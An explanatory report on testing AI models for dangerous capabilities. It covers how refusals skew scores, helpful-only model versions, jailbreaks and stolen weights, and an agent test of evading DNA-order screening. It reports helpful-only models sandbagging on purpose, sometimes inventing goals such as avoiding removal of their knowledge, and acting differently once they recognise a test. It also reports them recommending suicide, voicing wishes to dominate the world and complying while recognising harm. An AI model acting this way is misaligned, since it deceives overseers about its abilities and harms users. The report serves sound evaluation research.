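Suppose two models each answer 5% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. The first lacks the knowledge to answer more, while the second could answer 90% but refuses 17 of every 18 questions. If someone publishes a jailbreak that stops the refusals, the first model still scores 5%, but the second scores 90%. A developer who had seen only the original scores would have protected both models equally.

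Testing a model that refuses can also lead to circular reasoning. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model scores low because it refuses, and the developer chooses lighter safeguards because of that score, the developer has mistaken the effect of a safeguard for evidence that the model needs less protection.

Refusals are also easier to change than knowledge. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same weights can therefore score differently on the same test, depending on whether the user has been flagged.

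Safeguard tests need their own method because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI ran simulated attackers against Astra over many turns of conversation and counted a defence as successful only if the model avoided unsafe help in every one of *n* attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting an answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. A model that refuses 99% of the questions on a capability test would score almost nothing, even though an attacker who keeps trying might well get an answer.

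### Open, stolen and hosted models

The relevance of a test without refusals depends on who controls the weights. If the weights are open, users will have something close to the model tested. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially switch off any filter supplied alongside the weights, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had more than three million downloads a month.

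In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of frontier open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. But they also note that a modified version can spread. One capable group could remove the refusals and share the result with many people who could not have done it themselves, although those people would still need the hardware to run it.

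Stolen weights pose the same problem. A thief gets the model without the provider's filters, monitoring or power to ban accounts, and can then remove its refusals. How well a company should guard its weights therefore depends on what the model can do without refusals. For example, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 Standard includes requirements for security as well as deployment, and the company chooses which standard to apply partly based on capability tests.

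An ordinary user of a hosted model has to get past both the model's refusals and the provider's other defences, and the provider can correct a weakness after release. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of proprietary models can tolerate higher capability thresholds because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. They want developers of open-weight models to take further precautions at a lower level of measured capability.

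Some customers use hosted models without the full safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, had additional safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. Its release shows that testing a model without certain safeguards can match the conditions of a real product, although Mythos 5 was not necessarily a helpful-only model.

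### What the laboratories test

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during its development. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes three kinds:

- several snapshots with broad safety training
- several helpful-only snapshots, without safeguards or other harmlessness training
- the final candidate for release

Some snapshots did best in biology and related fields, and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore considered the scores of every snapshot in its final assessment. Many of its published results for dangerous capabilities come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

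Taking the highest score reduces the risk of missing an ability that doesn't appear in one version, but it also inflates the result slightly through chance. If six snapshots all have a true accuracy of 50%, and measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best of the six will score about 54% on average. Overestimating ability is a sensible error for a safety decision, but it complicates comparisons with a model that the developer tested only once.

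Anthropic has continued to use helpful-only versions in 2026, including one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign. Anthropic reports that the fully trained model refused, and that the helpful-only version was well short of being able to run such a campaign autonomously. The refusal alone would not have shown whether Opus 5 could run one. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in its influence-campaign test.

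In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of its o3 model as an upper-bound comparison. The researchers had removed gpt-oss's refusals, so comparing it with an o3 that still refused would have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to o3 than it was.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Critical capability includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. GPT-6 Astra could still refuse in the tests for the High level, so OpenAI used classifiers on the model's activations to identify refusals, then calculated a second score that counted every refusal as a correct answer. The thresholds in the table come from the performance of human experts.

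| Test | Threshold | Original score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changed the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test, where it moved Astra from well below the threshold to well above it. The two scores differ by 16 of the test's 60 questions. The ProtocolQA result is the most conclusive of the four. Astra stayed below the threshold even with full credit for everything it refused, so refusals can't explain the shortfall. The result also shows that the difficulty gpt-oss had with this test in 2025 has persisted in a much stronger model.

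This kind of upper bound counts refusals as correct answers, so a model can look more capable by refusing more often, and one that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused considerably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than new ability. The adjusted score is useful for checking whether a model could be above a threshold, but it is a poor way to measure progress between models.

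For the Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version in areas where it has deliberately trained its models to refuse. The four current tests involve predicting the results of biological experiments, and Astra crossed none of the thresholds. On a test about protein function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the other version 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about how viruses enter cells, they scored 0.45 and 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Scores this close suggest that refusals had little effect on these tests. The helpful-only version is not always the stronger one, and such versions have flaws that can make their scores too low.

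A system card should identify the model version behind each score, because readers can't interpret a low score without it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, and specifies that the tests used a single agent unless otherwise stated, but that detail doesn't show whether the model could refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least covers capabilities and safeguards in separate parts.

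### What outside testers can learn from a refusing model

An outside tester can test only the versions that a developer supplies. In April 2026, the non-profit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off its biological content filter for these versions, but the models could still refuse. SecureBio compared the results with those of other companies' models, some of which refused very often.

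SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores exclude the questions a model declined. By this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and refused no questions. Only Claude Opus 4 scored higher, and it refused more than half the questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. Two models scored higher on that test: GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%.

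Opus 4 was nearly a year older than GPT-5.5. It may have known more molecular biology, but it may also have answered an easier selection of questions.

Refusals had a different effect on SecureBio's tests of AI agents, where the model carries out a task with software tools. GPT-5.5 often declined and then did part of the task anyway. In one test, it partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts but still typically submitted a partly correct answer. In another, it stated a refusal in every run, but some runs still earned points because it researched an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio excluded such runs from its corrected scores even when they earned points. Excluding them discards evidence of what the model can do, but scoring them as zero would be wrong.

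The direct solution is to give the tester a helpful-only version of the model with the provider's filters turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls this version "railfree". OpenAI provided railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what a tester gains from having several versions of the same underlying model. One version had the filters turned off but kept the model's own refusals, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protection that OpenAI planned for the public. The table gives results on a test of whether an agent can evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders.

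| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% of the equivalent GPT-6 Astra. The model could therefore do much of the work, but the public version's refusals prevented it from doing so.

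With its filters off, the first version surprisingly refused almost none of the requests, though earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this test without a filter. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. A tester with access only to the production system would have seen a 100% refusal rate throughout, and would not have known that one of its two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, was nearly gone. SecureBio considers this layer important because an attacker may be able to get past the filters with a jailbreak, and a provider may turn them off for trusted customers.

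The choice of version affects scores much less on tests that models seldom refuse to answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between about 59% and 62%.

### The bias in scoring only answered questions

When a model refuses part of a test, the assessor can count the refusals as wrong, count them as correct or leave them out. Leaving them out gives the right result only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

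A hypothetical test has 50 routine questions and 50 hazardous ones. Without refusals, the model would get 40 of the routine questions and 20 of the hazardous ones right, for a true accuracy of 60%. If it refuses five routine questions and 45 hazardous ones, chosen at random within each group, it gets 36 of the remaining 45 routine questions right and two of the remaining five hazardous ones.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
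|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 38 / 100 | 38% |
| Left out | 38 / 50 | 76% |
| Counted as correct | (38 + 50) / 100 | 88% |

None of these is close to 60%. The score that leaves out refusals is 16 points too high because the model mostly answered the questions it was more likely to get right.

The size of this error has an exact formula. For each question, let *c* be 1 if the model would answer correctly and 0 if not, and let *a* be 1 if it answers at all and 0 if it refuses. Then

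accuracy on answered questions − true accuracy = Cov(c, a) / P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of questions the model answers. Cov(c, a) is the covariance, which is positive if the model tends to answer the questions it would get right and zero if refusing is unrelated to being right. In the example, the covariance is 0.38 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.50 gives the error of 0.16.

Dividing by the fraction of questions answered makes scores especially unreliable for models that refuse often. A covariance of 0.02 shifts the score by 2.5 percentage points if the model answers 80% of the questions, but by 20 points if it answers only 10%. Opus 4 answered fewer than 10% of the questions about human pathogens, so even a weak correlation between refusing and being wrong could account for its lead.

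A model's score can also be too low if it refuses exactly the questions it could answer in detail and is scored only on the rest. An assessor usually can't tell from the refusals alone whether the score is too high or too low.

Counting refusals first as wrong and then as correct gives lower and upper limits on a model's true accuracy. The gap between them equals the share of questions refused. For Opus 4 on the human pathogen test, the gap would be more than 90 points, which is too wide to be useful. On ProtocolQA, Astra's range was only four points wide and lay entirely below the threshold, so testers did not need a helpful-only version to establish that its true accuracy was below the threshold.

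Scoring GPT-5.5 only on the questions that Opus 4 answered would make the comparison fairer, because both scores would cover the same questions. But it wouldn't measure how well Opus 4 could have answered the questions it refused, which are probably the ones that matter most.

SecureBio similarly warns that its refusal-corrected scores measure performance on the questions a model answered, not the help available to the public. When it compared how well GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 refused harmful prompts, the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of OpenAI's filters, but the GPT-5.5 figure did not. SecureBio therefore drew no clear conclusion about how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse in public use.

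### Disclosure by developers of open-weight models

Tests without refusals matter most for open-weight models, yet few of their developers publish any. Tests of these models must cover more than a helpful-only version, because an attacker can also train the model on dangerous material or connect it to new tools. Casper and colleagues call such tests model tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for judging real-world risk. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a rare example from a developer.

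Testing a model with its refusals intact is a weak substitute for testing it without them, because users can remove the refusals. Independent researchers can run the missing tests later, as Hossain and colleagues did with 21 models, but by then the weights are public.

Some developers have begun to accept the principle. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote a framework together in November 2026 (Tse et al.). They acknowledge that malicious users can strip out safety features and that a developer can no longer track a model once its weights are public. They also distinguish a model's capability, which is all that a test without refusals measures, from three other things that affect the risk: where people use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm.

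Even if a developer has publicly committed to a framework, no one can judge a particular model until the developer publishes scores from a version that someone has seriously tried to make dangerous.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results for a model both without its safeguards and with them. Either set alone can mislead. The combinations lead to different decisions:

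| Dangerous capability without safeguards | With safeguards | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Little added risk, even if the safeguards fail |
| High | Low | Safety depends on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secure |
| High | High | The safeguards do not work |

If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model lacks a hazardous capability or has it and refuses to use it. Releasing the weights might be reasonable if the model lacks the capability, but reckless if it only refuses. Results without safeguards, on their own, don't show whether the public version is well protected.

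Claude Opus 5 belongs in the first row for influence campaigns because it could not run one autonomously and also refused. GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in the second row for evading DNA screening. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had disclosed by early 2025 and found that the companies rarely tested both versions of a model and often described the results too vaguely to inform policy. Anthropic and OpenAI now do better on some tests, but neither publishes results for both versions on every test.

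The companies had already accepted much of this argument in their policies. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic told its evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and to test models without safety training that could obscure their capabilities. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI called for a version of the model that almost never refuses on the relevant tests, even if the company has to make one specially.

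The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to testing the most capable models thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating them. The Code also calls for giving independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if the developer has one.

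Government institutes test both capability and safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for biological and cyber risks. The UK's AI Security Institute published principles in 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, then gathers evidence that they do. Because this evidence concerns only the safeguards, it can't replace a measurement of what the model could do.

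Detailed results can help an attacker, for example by revealing which dangerous tasks a model does well. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give approved government bodies the full results and meet a minimum standard for what they tell the public.

### Whether such tests overstate the risk

A developer of a well-guarded hosted model can reasonably object that a helpful-only score measures a model its customers can't use. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on evading DNA screening, while the public configuration refused every request. Treating the first figure as the risk posed by the public version would be a serious mistake. Exaggerating the risk may also lead a provider to block legitimate research, and some providers' filters already reject a large share of routine biology tasks.

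The objection is correct about how to interpret the score, but the test is still necessary. To claim that safeguards make a capable model safe, a developer needs to know how capable the model is and how reliable the safeguards are. If the model scores high without refusals, the developer may still be able to release it through a hosted service. But that release depends on the safeguards, so the developer needs separate evidence that they hold up against determined attackers. Tse and colleagues likewise allow higher thresholds for proprietary models only if the safeguards are effective.

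That evidence can also go out of date quickly. A new jailbreak or a change in training can weaken a safeguard overnight. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, no longer refused requests that its predecessors had always declined. The capability remains in the weights throughout, and would still be there if somebody stole them.

Even a helpful-only model may be capable of more than its score shows. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because further fine-tuning, better tools or more time on a task could bring out abilities that its tests missed.

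## Whether a helpful-only model gives a true reading

A helpful-only score is meant to show what the ordinary model could do if it never refused. But the helpful-only version is a different model, and the training that produces it may leave some refusals in place or change behaviour unrelated to refusing. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to choose weaker safeguards than the model needs.

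Researchers have only recently begun to study these errors. In December 2025, Ko, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* that no public framework existed for training or evaluating such models. In 2026, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* compared five helpful-only models on a range of behaviours.

### Five helpful-only models

Three of the five were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, were Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without its refusal direction. A dash in the table means that the researchers did not single the model out for that problem.

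| Helpful-only model | Refused harmful requests | Underperformed on purpose more than the ordinary model | Expressed regret after complying | Gave misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | No | – | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often | No | Often | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Less often | Yes, much more | – | – |
| Jinx 32B | – | No | Often | Often |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | – | No | – | Sometimes |

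The models failed in different ways, so no single correction would work for all of them. The team could not explain the differences because the developers have not published how they trained these models.

### Refusals that remain

If a helpful-only model still refuses some questions and the assessor counts those as wrong, its score is too low. Sonnet 4.5 still refused some requests on StrongREJECT and several other tests. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini also refused in some subjects, although it was often easier to jailbreak in those subjects than the original o3-mini.

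Skipping refusal training doesn't reliably prevent refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes an experiment in which several base models were taught to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some of them often refused harmful requests. They had probably learned to refuse during pretraining.

Anthropic has checked how often its helpful-only models hold back during real hazard assessments. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,700 transcripts of the helpful-only version taking automated biology tests, and look for refusals, deliberate errors or low effort. A researcher then read the transcripts that scored above a threshold. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In two, it decided not to try very hard to evade the screening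 of DNA orders.

Those eight transcripts are about 0.5% of the total. If the model had lost every point in all eight, its average score would have fallen by at most half a percentage point. The effect on the screening test alone could have been larger, because the clearest cases of hesitation came from that test.

Anthropic considers a significant effect unlikely, partly because the model pointed out the limits of its work, so an expert working with it would notice any hesitation and could overcome it. This argument is convincing for tests that people run, but less so for automated tests, which may score the output without accounting for the caveats.

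In one transcript, the helpful-only Mythos 5 justified answering partly by saying that the task looked like a safety evaluation. The answer is still evidence of capability, but a model that complies because it recognises a test may refuse more often when the test is more realistic.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Like a refusal, it makes the score too low, but it is harder to correct for. An assessor can count refusals and work out how much they could have changed the score, whereas a deliberately wrong answer looks like ignorance.

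*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested whether models would sandbag, or underperform on purpose, on arithmetic problems they could easily solve. In one version, the system prompt gave the model a goal, and a document it read during the task implied that a high score would interfere with that goal. A second version included the document but no goal. When given a goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5.

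The models' written reasoning suggests why. The ordinary model often identified the situation as an evaluation and rejected the set-up, while the helpful-only model explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The helpful-only model's behaviour looks more like excessive obedience than a wish to hide its abilities. The ordinary model's better result is hard to interpret, because the model might have behaved differently if it hadn't recognised the test.

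A helpful-only model may do badly on a test that implies a poor result would serve its goal. A typical set of biology questions gives it no reason to, so this tendency need not affect the score. The risk is greater in tests of AI agents, which often give the model a role, a goal and a collection of documents, any of which could suggest that a poor result would help.

For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed 500 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version, and its grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in 500 is

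(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so a higher rate is unlikely if the grading model catches every case. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to about 1.2%. The grading model worked from the transcripts, so it would probably miss a model that gave a plausible wrong answer without revealing its intention. Anthropic also reports that the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of hazardous biology tasks.

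### Regret, agreement and slanted answers

Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned harmful answers they had just given as inappropriate when users questioned them. This does not affect single-question tests, because the assessor already has the answer. In a long task, the score could be too low if the model abandons or weakens its earlier work.

Anthropic found a similar inconsistency when it compared the helpful-only Mythos 5 with the ordinary version in about 1,450 simulated investigations of each. The helpful-only version recognised that an AI agent should not cooperate with misuse, but cooperated anyway. Both findings fit the earlier evidence that, after anti-refusal training, a model still recognises harm but no longer refuses because of it.

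Of the five helpful-only models, all except Sonnet 4.5 tended to support users who expressed delusions. Training a model never to refuse may also have taught it not to question what users tell it. This could make its score too low or too high. If a tester starts from a scientific mistake, a model that builds on the mistake will do worse than one that corrects it. If testers rate how helpful the model was, an agreeable model may get a higher rating than its advice deserves.

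The second error could realistically occur in expert assessments. Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 and rate how feasible they were. Reviewers found that the model offered optimistic plans and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic saw these problems in the ordinary version too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one. The same flaw could therefore raise the experts' ratings while making the plans less likely to work.

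A model can also stop refusing and give false or one-sided answers instead, as some Qwen models do on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One of the researchers behind *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* published results for questions on these subjects, with the models reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Refused | Gave an answer slanted towards the Party |
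|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 5.0% | 50.0% |

Ablation removed every refusal, but the share of slanted answers rose by 24 percentage points. The ablated model would look like a perfect helpful-only model if judged only by its refusal count, but a test of its knowledge of these subjects would still give too low a score. Removing refusals might also fail to reveal what a model knows about pathogens if its developer had trained it to give false answers about them.

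### Misalignment on ordinary questions

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. On a standard set of eight questions, Jinx suggested crimes and dangerous acts to users, expressed a wish to dominate the world, and occasionally cited instructions it had never been given to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so it could help users better.

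OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o had a narrower problem. The company had left refusals out of the model's training data and then rewarded it for answering every request. Wang and colleagues asked it 44 questions and classed 7% of its answers as misaligned, meaning that they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In about half of these misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide to someone who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless advice about dangerous activities.

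Misaligned answers confined to a few subjects would barely affect a score in biology or cybersecurity. But the problem can grow if an assessor trains the model further, as OpenAI did to find the worst that gpt-oss could do. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to as much as three times its original level, though most still concerned the same subjects. The team did not investigate whether other models respond this way.

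*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested whether anti-refusal training causes these side effects by applying it to three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two from the Qwen family. All three showed some misalignment, which generally increased as training went on. An assessor who keeps training a model to remove its last few refusals may therefore make it differ more from the original in other ways.

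As a control, the team fine-tuned models on the same amount of harmless data. These models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment, so the side effects seem to come from the anti-refusal data rather than from fine-tuning in general. However, the control models were trained only on example answers, while the helpful-only models also went through reinforcement learning. The control models' low compliance also contrasts with the results of Guo and colleagues, who found that training on 100 harmless examples sometimes ended most refusals.

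The existing helpful-only models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, even though they could follow other instructions. This shouldn't affect a capability score, because no capability test tells the model to refuse. But it means an assessor can't use a helpful-only model to judge how much protection a cautious system prompt would add to the ordinary version.

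### Training a consistent helpful-only character

Anti-refusal training rewards a model for complying but gives it no consistent account of why it complies. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* proposes teaching the model such an account, using a method adapted from *Open Character Training* (2025). The method shapes an assistant's personality around a written constitution, and *Open Character Training* tested it with 11 personas.

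The team wrote a constitution for a model that helps with every request, and tried two ways of teaching it to the model. The first added questions about the constitution to the anti-refusal training. The second also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The team wanted the model to treat helpfulness as part of its character, not as an exception to its usual values.

Compared with simple anti-refusal training, both methods reduced misalignment and regret while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models were also better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers. Models trained on the synthetic documents very rarely expressed regret. To check whether the misalignment was merely hidden, the team made harmful requests first and then asked questions about seeking power. The document-trained models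 became slightly more misaligned, but were still much less misaligned than other helpful-only models.

Several problems remained. The models still often supported users' delusions, which the training was meant to prevent. They showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first, and sometimes described themselves as ordinary models trained to be harmless. They were also colder than the originals. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, the models often answered without expressing sympathy.

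The helpful-only models trained on documents sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, significantly more often than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only models, whether or not they had a goal. When they had no goal, they occasionally invented one in their reasoning, such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge.

Sandbagging is a worse problem for measuring capability than regret or misaligned answers, because it lowers the score and can pass for ignorance, while the other two are easy to see and often have little effect on the score. An assessor might therefore prefer the version trained only with questions about the constitution, even though its character is less consistent. The Haiku version trained on these questions often cited the constitution in its reasoning or noted that it had no reason to refuse, while the version trained on documents almost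 never did.

The team also had to write many of the desired behaviours into the constitution individually, including obeying system prompts that call for refusals, because a general instruction to be helpful was not enough. Character training may therefore fix only the faults that a developer already knows about.

### Checks an assessor can run

An assessor should first measure how often the helpful-only model still refuses questions on the hazard test. A low refusal rate on StrongREJECT is not enough, because a model can comply there and still refuse detailed virology questions.

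Refusals have become harder to count. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that older models such as Llama 2 refused in stock phrases, while newer ones may start answering normally and decline much later. Small models also often agree to help and then write something useless, which even people find hard to classify. The paper's two automated judges agreed 84% of the time, and neither was clearly better. If all the disagreements go the same way, one judge could report a refusal rate of 2% and the other 18%. It is safer to report both figures and have a person read the replies on which the judges disagree.

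The assessor should also compare the helpful-only model with the original on subjects that neither model refuses to discuss. If the helpful-only model does worse at general science or programming, its training has probably damaged it, and its hazard scores are likely too low. The comparison should include written answers and long tasks, because fine-tuning can make a model's writing worse without lowering its multiple-choice scores.

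Developers do not always compare the helpful-only model with the final model. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 in biology tests. It expected the two models' dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, but did not directly compare their performance.

A comparison needs enough questions to detect a loss. If two models each have a true accuracy *p* and take separate tests of *n* questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

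√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of less than about five points could therefore easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. Even identical scores rule out only general damage, since a model could do well in general science and still hold back on pathogens.

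Finally, the assessor can compare helpful-only versions made in different ways, such as by fine-tuning and by ablation. These methods seem to have different weaknesses. A commenter on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* described a week of informal experiments with both. Ablation left a model's other tendencies mostly unchanged but did not end all its refusals, while fine-tuning led to fuller compliance and some misalignment in these experiments. If two such versions get similar scores, a flaw in either method is less likely to have determined the result.

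Comparing the versions question by question is more informative than comparing their overall scores. Suppose a fine-tuned version answers 60 of 100 open-ended questions correctly, an ablated version answers 55, and both get 45 of the same questions right. Together they answer 60 + 55 − 45 = 70. Unless the fine-tuning taught the model some of the answers, the original probably had the knowledge to answer about 70, more than either version answered alone. Multiple-choice results need a correction for guessing, because two versions that knew nothing and guessed independently among four options would together get 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44% of the questions right.

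Agreement between versions is weaker evidence if they share a flaw. Two versions trained on the same compliant answers may refuse the same questions, and any version of a model that learned to give slanted answers may keep giving them. When the versions disagree, the highest score is usually the safest to use, because most known errors make a score too low.
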